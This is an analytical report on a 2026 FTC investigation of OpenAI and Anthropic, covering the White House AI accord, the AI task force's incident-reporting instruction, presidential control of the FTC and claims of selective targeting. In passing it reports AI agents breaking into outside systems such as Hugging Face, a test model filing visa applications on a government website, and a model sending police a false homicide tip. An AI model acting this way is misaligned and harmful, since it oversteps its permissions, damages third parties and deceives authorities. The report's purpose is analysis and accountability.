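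The record mostly suggests that the investigation does not conflict with the administration's reliance on self-policing. The FTC had probably opened its investigation by July, so it didn't go back on a deal the president had just made. The accord also contains only the companies' promises, and the government did not agree to stop enforcing the law in return. Trump did call the accord "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), but he seems to have meant protection for the public. Even if he meant the companies, a spoken remark wouldn't give them immunity.

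The White House's later conduct also suggests that it saw no conflict. On 4 October, Trump made Andrew Ferguson one of the leaders of a task force meant to build on the accord, four days after Ferguson's agency confirmed that it was investigating two of the signatories.

The investigation still conflicts with self-policing in practice, because self-policing works best when people inside a company write frank reports about its failures, and the FTC can demand those reports. Suppose an outside auditor reports to a lab's board that the lab's monitor misses most break-ins. The board needs to know this, but the report would also be strong evidence against the lab, so the lab's lawyers might ask the auditor to write less or to deliver the worst findings by phone.

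Calling the report legally privileged may not help. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to lawyers for customers who were suing the bank, because it would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. An audit that a company has promised the president looks like the same kind of document. Banks and airlines face similar problems, but the accord has no provision to deal with this one.

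### Old laws and voluntary promises together

The investigation and the accord are consistent if the administration's policy is to avoid new rules for AI while enforcing existing laws. A city could require restaurants to pass an inspection before they open, or it could let anyone open one and act against those that poison their customers. The administration prefers something like the second approach for AI, with voluntary promises in place of the inspection.

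Trump and his officials have described roughly this policy. Reuters reported on 30 September that Trump had repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax and had also said the government could use existing laws against AI companies for harm they cause. On the day of the accord, according to Raw Story, Vice President JD Vance said that companies must build products that are "safe and good for American consumers" and suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC had a role if they fell short. Ferguson's warning about companies that use regulation to build a "moat" is part of the same argument.

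The investigation may even help the administration defend self-policing. Raw Story notes that it provides a talking point against those in Congress and the industry who want an entirely new framework for AI. Officials can cite the investigation when critics object that nobody is enforcing anything.

Political pressure probably played a part too. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, called the investigation one of several steps the administration had taken to show "a firm hand" after the summer's incidents. Political pressure would explain why officials talked about the investigation so readily, but it can't fully explain why the FTC opened it, since most of the incidents weren't public when it did.

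This is the best-supported of the three explanations, but it leaves a large gap. The FTC can act only on harm to consumers or on statements likely to mislead them. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may not harm any consumers until someone uses it that way, and by then a consumer-protection case would be of little use. In the accord, the companies promised to monitor for this danger. So the administration relies almost entirely on self-policing for the worst risks, and the investigation does little to support it.

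### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

A voluntary promise can become enforceable if breaking it deceives people. No law requires most websites to promise to keep customers' data private, but a website that makes that promise and breaks it may have deceived people. The FTC has used this argument since the 1990s, when it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of sharing members' information without their permission after saying it wouldn't.

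The case against the drug company Eli Lilly is closer to the labs' situation because the breach was an accident. In 2001 an employee sent an email to 669 people who had signed up for reminders about the antidepressant Prozac, and every recipient could see the others' addresses. The FTC argued that Lilly, by promising privacy, had implied that it took reasonable care to protect the information, but had not properly trained or supervised the employee. By the same reasoning, a lab that advertises "robust" controls might be implying that it has tested them.

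The FTC has also brought charges over allegedly broken promises to follow an industry's own code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the agency accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking and falsely claiming to follow a self-regulatory code for online advertisers. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, so the amount is a poor guide to what a lab would face for a first offence.

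**Is a pledge to the president a statement to consumers?** The FTC's deception test concerns what is likely to mislead consumers, but the companies made this pledge to the president. The nearest precedent is the Safe Harbor program, under which companies that moved Europeans' personal data to the United States certified to the Commerce Department that they would follow certain privacy principles. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be taking part, but it usually relied on claims on the companies' own websites. The government had also designed Safe Harbor with FTC enforcement in mind, whereas the accord has no arrangement for it.

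A lab would therefore argue that it had made a political commitment to the government, not to consumers. The accord weakens this argument, because its stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Trump also published it, as the executives must have expected, so a lab that signed it can't easily claim that it was addressing only him.

Some support comes from a California case about Nike. A consumer sued the company under state law, claiming it had made false statements in press releases and letters to university officials that defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's highest court ruled 4–3 that these statements could count as commercial speech even though they weren't ordinary advertisements. Nike appealed to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed the case without deciding it, and the parties settled. A federal court wouldn't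 have to follow the California ruling, and the narrow vote shows how uncertain the question is.

The FTC would avoid most of this difficulty if a lab repeated its promise on a product page or in a sales presentation. The table gives an invented example for each part of the accord.

| Promise in the accord | What a lab might tell customers | What FTC staff might find | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
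| Internal controls | "Our controls keep agents out of other people's systems" | Logs of 30 break-ins in the previous month | Strong |
| Internal team | "A dedicated team checks our safeguards every week" | The team has two members and has made one check | Fairly strong |
| Outside auditor | "Independently audited" | The auditor examined one product, or reported serious failures | Strong if customers would take the claim to cover the product they bought |
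| Board committee | "Our directors oversee safety" | The committee has never met | Easy to show that the claim is false, harder to show that customers cared |

The last row raises the question of whether a promise is material. Few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's board committees. A hospital or bank that buys AI agents is more likely to care who checks them, so a case based on claims to business customers might be easier to win.

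The accord's vagueness also protects the companies, because a lab can claim "robust" controls on almost any evidence. The promise that models won't enter technical systems in unintended ways is more definite, and a single break-in could violate it. But a court might read it as a promise to take reasonable precautions, since nobody can guarantee what an agent will do.

The FTC could apply the accord only to what companies did or claimed after signing it on 29 September. The accord can't explain why the investigation began, and the agency can't apply it to the attack on Hugging Face in July. The companies' first deadlines had not arrived by early December, so there could hardly be a clear case of a broken promise yet. Even missing a deadline wouldn't be deceptive if the company openly admitted it.

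This gives labs an awkward incentive to sign the accord and then say nothing about it, because boasting about compliance gives the FTC specific claims to check. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the labs' comparable promises to the Biden White House. The accord could become useful to the agency in 2027, but for now it adds little to the privacy policies and marketing materials that FTC staff have already demanded.

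### How the administration's position changed

In 2025 the Trump administration mainly wanted the FTC to do less about AI. Its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that they did not rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the agency's existing orders and settlements, so that the FTC could change or cancel any that had the same effect. The review of investigations would have covered the FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI if that was still open, but it did not prevent the agency from starting new ones.

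The clearest result came on 22 December 2025, when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the AI writing company. The order had barred Rytr from selling any service for generating consumer reviews. The FTC cited the Action Plan and concluded that the original complaint had not alleged enough facts to show a violation of Section 5. Because the agency gave both a political and a legal reason, it is hard to judge how much the legal one mattered. But Ferguson had made the legal argument in his dissent more than a year earlier, under Biden, so he didn't invent it to suit the plan.

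Also in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also told the FTC to publish a policy statement within 90 days explaining when a state law that makes developers alter a model's truthful outputs conflicts with Section 5. For example, if a state required a model to adjust accurate answers to avoid a discriminatory effect, the developer would supposedly have to deceive its users to comply.

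The 90 days ended on 11 March 2026, but the FTC did not publish its proposal on the "suppression of accuracy" until 1 July. Such a statement has limited effect because courts decide whether a federal law overrides a state one. But the order shows that the White House wanted at the time to use Section 5 to protect AI developers from state governments.

The FTC kept examining AI companies during this period, but Workado's accuracy claims and children's use of chatbots were ordinary consumer-protection subjects. Rogue agents were not yet a priority for the White House either. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national framework for AI legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, creators, free speech and the workforce among the framework's subjects, but not AI systems that break into computers.

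Security became more prominent in June. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced models, according to Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight. They called it a "notable shift" from a nearly hands-off approach. The order also prioritized enforcing existing criminal laws against cyberattacks that use AI and gave central roles to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury.

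But SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center* reports that the June order also prevented the government from requiring developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model. Trump had delayed signing an earlier version in May because he worried that a 90-day review would disadvantage US companies against China. The order therefore combined voluntary review with enforcement of existing law almost four months before the accord. The FTC probably opened its investigation within weeks of the order, though no report connects the two.

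Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The change doesn't alter the FTC's powers, because Section 5 doesn't mention AI under either name.

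The administration opposed mandatory safety rules for AI throughout these 14 months but became more willing to use old laws against the largest AI companies. The summer's break-ins probably explain much of that change. But the June order came before most of them became public, so officials had already begun to take the security risks more seriously.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force?

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies, consumer groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

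Trump named four people to lead the AI task force: Jay Clayton, Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. So news reports disagree about who leads it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and Ferguson would both head it, while the headline of the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names only Clayton as leader.

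Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, call Ferguson, Kupor and Michael "co-chairs". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes Clayton as the chair and Michael as a vice chair. Clayton probably leads the task force, and the other three are vice chairs whom some reporters call co-chairs. Ferguson would therefore be a senior member but not the head.

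The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027. Ruberry's article implies that the period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, which would make the task force's report due on 1 February. The task force also agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

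According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. They assigned two jobs that concern self-policing more directly. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord, and Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks and other failures.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. US stockbrokers have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to belong, and the SEC supervises it. Without a similar law,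 an AI organization could discipline only the companies that chose to join, and those companies could leave if disciplined.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the industry to work with the government and others. The history of stockbroking suggests that the government needs some power to compel companies.

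### The instruction to report incidents

The task force first acted publicly on 9 October, six days before it had a charter. Anthropic had told the government about several incidents it discovered in late September. Curi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's test models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

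The State Department did not process any of the applications, and an official there said that nobody had hacked its systems. The task force's leaders still described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Legally, fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and no official has alleged that anyone at Anthropic intended to deceive.

The leaders told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organizations affected, and to help anyone harmed. They then said all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent the incidents from happening again. The leaders called the process "a critical national security obligation". Gold described the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

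### Does the instruction have legal force?

On the available evidence, the task force has no legal authority of its own. Its statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order, and Curi and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what would happen to a company that disobeyed. The task force's leaders refer to a "memorandum of understanding" with the labs, which is almost certainly the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and none of its four steps requires a company to report incidents to the government.

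A president can give orders to federal agencies but generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Invoking national security did not give Truman that authority, and a task force's statement is a much weaker instrument than his executive order.

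Other laws require companies to disclose some incidents, but the task force was asking for far more. Every state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so 20 unprocessed visa applications would not qualify.

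It also left the important terms, including "incident", undefined. If "incident" covers the tens of thousands of potential cases that labs and researchers were already reviewing, the government will receive more reports than it can read. If each company decides which cases count, the instruction differs little from self-policing.

The instruction may work anyway, because the officials who wrote it have power in their other jobs. The Pentagon, where Michael works, agreed with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to use their technology on classified networks, and a company that hid an incident could lose such business. Ferguson's agency can compel documents. A company that does report must tell the truth, since knowingly lying to federal officials about something important is a crime.

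The FTC could not punish a company merely for ignoring the task force, but it might treat hiding a breach from the people affected as unfair or deceptive. In 2022 it acted against CafePress, a website that sold customized goods, partly because the company failed for months to tell customers about a large theft of their data. If a lab publicly agreed to follow the instruction and then hid an incident, the agency could also argue that the lab had misled its customers.

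Anthropic published an account of several incidents late on the day of the instruction, and both it and OpenAI disclosed more cases in October. The two companies had been publishing such accounts since July, so although this looks like compliance, it is hard to tell how much difference the instruction made. A better test would be whether a company that had not been disclosing incidents disclosed an embarrassing one.

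The instruction suggests that the administration does not rely only on voluntary promises and existing law. Ten days after Trump praised self-policing, officials announced a new duty for a whole industry without going through Congress. They will probably need a law to enforce that duty against a company that refuses.

### Trump's statements in November

Trump's position softened a little during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). By early November he was telling reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).

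Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This is compatible with his earlier remark about "guardrails" if that word means company promises and existing laws, and "regulation" means new binding rules. Trump has not defined either word, though, and may not have had this distinction in mind.

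An FTC case against one company for misleading its customers would fit easily with both statements, because it would apply a law that long predates AI. A settlement that dictated how several leading labs must test their models for years would be harder to distinguish from the robust regulation that Trump opposes, and the labs' lawyers would no doubt cite his words to the FTC.

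## Can the White House steer the investigation, and is Anthropic being singled out?

President Trump could legally steer the investigation, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he can dismiss FTC commissioners for any reason. No outlet is known to have reported that he or his staff have done so. Anthropic has warned investors that the government may single it out over its views on AI safety, and the Pentagon's treatment of the company gives it some grounds for the warning. Its grounds are much weaker with the FTC, because the agency sent OpenAI a similar demand on the same day and both companies had disclosed serious incidents.

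### How commissioners lost their protection

Congress gave the FTC some independence from the president. Five commissioners run the agency for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the FTC Act, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt ignored this limit in 1933, when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court sided with the estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a court or a legislature, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

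That ruling protected commissioners for 90 years. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse either of misconduct, but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said publicly that he had no doubt the president had the authority to fire them. Both commissioners sued, though Bedoya later left the case to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*.

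The lower courts ruled for Slaughter because the 1935 decision was about the same agency and the same law. An appeals court thought the government had "no likelihood of success", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. But the Supreme Court put Slaughter's reinstatement on hold, and on 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

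Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them under about 80 laws. The majority considered this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, and held that he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. If Metzger is right, the staff lawyers who draft the FTC's demands may also be less protected.

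### How the White House could influence the case

Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, had already reduced the FTC's independence in practice. It requires the heads of agencies like the FTC to coordinate their policies and priorities with the White House and to submit major rules for review. It also bars their employees from taking a legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order doesn't require Ferguson to get White House approval for a demand for documents, because such a demand isn't a rule. The limit on legal positions could matter more if the FTC sued. For example, if the attorney general decided that a hacked business is not a "consumer" under Section 5, the FTC's lawyers could not argue that it is.

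The FTC's rules have long allowed it to open an investigation at the president's request, so a request from Trump would not be improper in itself. Before 2025, a chairman could refuse and expect to stay on the commission, but now Trump could fire him immediately.

The president may never need to give an order, because a chairman who knows he can lose his job may choose cases he expects the president to like. Ferguson also works with White House officials on the Super Intelligence Force, so he has plenty of chances to learn what they want. Political influence of this kind is hard to prove or rule out because there may be no order on record.

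Trump could tell the FTC to drop the case or accept a mild settlement as easily as he could push it to attack a company. Given his opposition to robust regulation, leniency seems at least as likely. His power has limits in either direction. He can't make a judge find a violation of Section 5, and the First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for what it says.

### Who sits on the commission?

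At the end of 2025, the commission's only two members were Republicans, Ferguson and Mark Meador. A third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left in November to become the top federal prosecutor in Utah. Coverage of the investigation doesn't make clear whether Trump has filled any seats since. He doesn't have to appoint Democrats, because the law limits how many commissioners one party can have but doesn't reserve seats for the other.

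The FTC can act despite its empty seats. Senior staff can open an investigation without a vote. Commissioners must vote on the resolution behind a compulsory demand, but the FTC counts its quorum from the members in office, so two commissioners can approve one even though the commission has five seats.

A Democratic minority could not have blocked the demands to the labs, but it could have dissented publicly and explained its objections. Ferguson did this when he was in the minority and objected to the Rytr case. Without a dissenter, the public is less likely to learn whether anyone at the FTC thought the agency had chosen its targets for political reasons.

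### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave its warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes the main risk as "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic thinks its positions on AI regulation and safety could cause this. It might face investigations, selective application of the rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. The company also wrote of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

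Anthropic listed the FTC's investigation among its open disputes with Washington and told investors it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy, though it did not name Trump or his administration.

A warning like this is weak evidence that the danger is real. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely tell investors that changes in government policy could hurt them. Their lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one left out. However, Anthropic's warning is more specific than most, and some of what it describes had already happened.

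### Anthropic's disputes with the administration

The longest dispute is with the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court's account. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the terms, and Anthropic refused. Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

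Courts disagree about whether this was legal. In August a federal district judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge found that the actions were retaliatory and violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The 2–1 majority thought the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

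In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. The company responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Hegseth seemed pleased, posting that the department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved him right (Fortune, 2026). The controls had apparently ended by October, since Anthropic warned investors that the controls could return.

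The October dispute was about Anthropic's own conduct, specifically the visa applications that one of its test models had filed. It is weak evidence for the company's claim that it is being singled out, because Anthropic itself had told the government about the applications and any administration would probably have objected to them.

The administration has not been uniformly hostile to Anthropic. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune", while Emil Michael of the Pentagon said it was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The next day the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, expanded its agreement with the company. Federal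 agencies now get 40 percent off the price of using Claude, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). An administration with a single plan to punish Anthropic would be unlikely to make it easier for agencies to buy its product.

### Has the FTC treated Anthropic differently?

Curi wrote on 26 October that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. The timing does look bad, since the FTC demanded testimony on the day Anthropic was presenting itself to investors. The agency also has not confirmed by name any other company that received such a demand.

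The timing is weak evidence, though. Newspapers were describing Anthropic's prospectus by 3 October, so any demand that month would have come close to the share sale. Curi also reports that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. If so, the FTC singled out Anthropic mainly in what it told reporters.

OpenAI's treatment is the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic is being singled out. OpenAI received its demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic, and Curi describes the two demands as similar in length and subject. Yet OpenAI has better relations with President Trump than Anthropic does. Campaign-finance records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025. The FTC would be unlikely to include OpenAI if it were using the investigation to punish the administration's critics.

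The FTC probably did not include OpenAI to disguise an attack on Anthropic, because it had at least as much reason to investigate OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites. A neutral agency that read the two companies' disclosures over the summer would probably also have started with these two companies.

Even proof of unequal treatment might not help Anthropic much in court. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused a request from Moog Industries, an auto-parts maker, to postpone an FTC order until the agency had acted against competitors that did the same thing. The Court held that an agency with limited resources may choose whom to pursue first unless it plainly abuses its discretion. Anthropic would need to show a forbidden motive as well as unequal treatment.

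### What the silence about Google, Meta and xAI shows

No outlet has reported a demand to Google, Meta or xAI, but they could have received one that hasn't become public. Google and Meta have to keep shareholders informed, but a single request for documents may not be important enough to companies of their size to require disclosure.

The FTC may also have planned to send demands to Google and Meta later. Their models had entered other companies' systems, but both companies had disclosed fewer incidents than OpenAI. By early December, less than two months had passed since the first demands, and the agency had said it would send more.

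xAI would be the most revealing omission. In January 2026 its chatbot, Grok, was making sexualized images of real people at users' request, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Such images are closer to the FTC's usual work than a break-in during a security test. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, was also a senior adviser to Trump in 2025. If it later emerged that the FTC had never asked xAI anything, the other labs could reasonably suspect favouritism. But the agency might answer that the investigation was about agents, since no report describes an xAI agent breaking into anyone's systems.

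### Media Matters v. FTC

The Media Matters case is the best guide to a claim of retaliation. In November 2023 Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported that companies' ads on X, Musk's social network, had appeared next to antisemitic posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, sent its own 16-page demand for 20 categories of material, including the group's editorial methods and budgets.

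Media Matters sued the FTC in June 2025. To win, it would have to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. On 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued. The FTC appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to lift the block in the meantime. The court refused, by two votes to one, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

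By that stage the FTC was disputing only the cause. The majority relied on four kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- Officials and Musk's companies had pursued Media Matters almost continuously since the article.
- The demand was very broad and reached into editorial decisions. It also did not identify the conduct or the law under investigation, although the FTC Act requires this.
- Ferguson had spoken, while seeking the chairmanship, of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts.
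- He had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing out that only one of the 17 demands the FTC had sent in its investigation of advertising boycotts went to Media Matters. The majority replied that the agency had not shown that the other demands were as broad. It also stressed that the facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Courts presume that agencies act in good faith, and the FTC could still have won by proving that it would have sent the demand anyway.

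The appeal ended without a ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated. In April 2026, after a hearing that went badly for it, the agency withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two organizations that rate news sources, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). The FTC said a settlement with advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters and the FTC agreed on 1 May to dismiss the appeal, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025, since updated). Media Matters dropped its lawsuit three days later, after the agency promised never to send it a substantially similar demand.

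Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory". It was close to one in practice, but it sets a modest precedent because the finding of retaliation was preliminary. Fighting a demand is also slow and expensive. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions, and FTC staff still asked for more.

The recipient of an FTC demand can probably challenge it in court more easily now than in 2025. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, the Supreme Court unanimously recognized in spring 2026 that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harms, in a case about an anti-abortion pregnancy center. Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that Media Matters argued the decision supported its right to sue before the FTC tried to enforce the demand.

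### What Anthropic or METR would have to show

The table compares the evidence that helped Media Matters with what is publicly known about Anthropic and METR.

| Evidence in the Media Matters case | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson had promised action against people with its views | He has criticized labs that ask for regulation, but is not known to have promised to investigate them for it | No hostile remarks reported |
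| Others had already targeted it | Trump's ban and the Pentagon's exclusion, though courts disagree about their legality | None reported |
| The demand reached into protected speech | Reported subjects are incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | No demand made public |
| The demand did not identify the suspected violation | Not public | Not public |
| The FTC did not argue that it would have sent the demand anyway | The FTC could point to the break-ins | The FTC could say that METR holds evidence about the labs |

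Anthropic could easily prove that the Constitution protects its policy advocacy, but it would have a much harder time proving that this advocacy caused the investigation. Most of the known hostility came from Trump and Hegseth, so Anthropic would need evidence that their hostility influenced the FTC, such as a message from the White House asking Ferguson to act against the company. Ferguson's remarks about labs that use regulation as a "moat" come closest to showing hostility of his own, but he made them in September, after the investigation had begun, and they apply to OpenAI as well.

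The FTC's demands to the two labs would be useful evidence if a court could compare them. Suppose the FTC had asked Anthropic, but not OpenAI, for its messages to members of Congress or its plans for political donations. Neither would help staff find out whether a customer was misled, so a judge might infer that the agency cared about the company's politics. If the demands are nearly identical, the claim that Anthropic was singled out is probably hopeless.

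Anthropic would also have trouble showing the kind of harm that let Media Matters sue early. Media Matters produced sworn statements that partners had stopped talking to it and that it had held back from reporting on the FTC. But Anthropic told investors that it would continue its advocacy, and the FTC's lawyers would surely quote that.

METR might find it easier to prove harm. Its research depends on lab employees who speak to it in confidence, and some might stop if they thought the FTC would read the notes. METR would need statements from people who had stopped, and the FTC's demand would have to be broad enough to explain why they did. But METR would still have to show that the FTC was reacting to something METR had published, and an agency investigating the attack on Hugging Face has an obvious reason to question a group that helped OpenAI examine it.

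## What could the investigation lead to?

The FTC could close the investigation quietly, settle with one or more labs, or bring a case. A large fine is unlikely at first, because a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. But a settlement could bind a lab for 20 years, and breaking it can cost $53,088 per violation. OpenAI faces a more immediate financial risk from the nine states that have sued it, because state consumer-protection laws generally allow penalties for a first violation.

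### Closure or a public report

The FTC can stop an investigation at any point and doesn't have to explain why. Sometimes it sends the company a closing letter, in which it normally warns that the closure doesn't mean the company obeyed the law. Anthropic would probably tell its investors about a closure, since it has already told them about the demand. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it has less reason to say anything.

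Curi described the October demands as a way to gather evidence "ahead of potential litigation". Every civil investigative demand has that purpose, so this description isn't a sign that FTC staff have decided to sue.

A public report would probably need a separate inquiry, because the FTC must keep most of what it collects through these demands confidential. The agency usually writes reports after a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it question companies that it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. A 6(b) study of break-ins by AI agents could cover Google, Meta and xAI as well as the two named labs. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that reviewing the answers, writing a report and getting approval to publish it often takes years.

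### A consent order

If the FTC finds a violation, the most likely result is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. The commissioners vote on a proposed order, take public comments for 30 days and then decide whether to make it final. Orders about privacy and data security typically last 20 years and often require an outside assessor to check the company every two years.

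An order against a lab could forbid false claims about its agents and require it to isolate hacking tests from the internet. It could also require the lab to tell people promptly when an agent has exposed their data. Some of these requirements would resemble commitments in the White House accord, but the lab could not abandon them, and the order could define what the assessor had to check.

An FTC order would be difficult to word. Since the LabMD ruling, the agency has had to describe the required steps precisely, but the best way to contain an AI agent may change within months, so a very precise order could be obsolete long before it expired.

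### An administrative complaint or a federal lawsuit

If a lab refuses to settle, the FTC can bring the case in its own administrative system. An administrative law judge hears the evidence, the losing side can appeal to the commissioners, and the company can then appeal to a federal court. The commissioners who approved the complaint may therefore decide whether their staff have proved it. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court let companies challenge the constitutionality of this system in a federal district court before the FTC's case against them ends. A well-funded lab could use such a challenge to delay the FTC.

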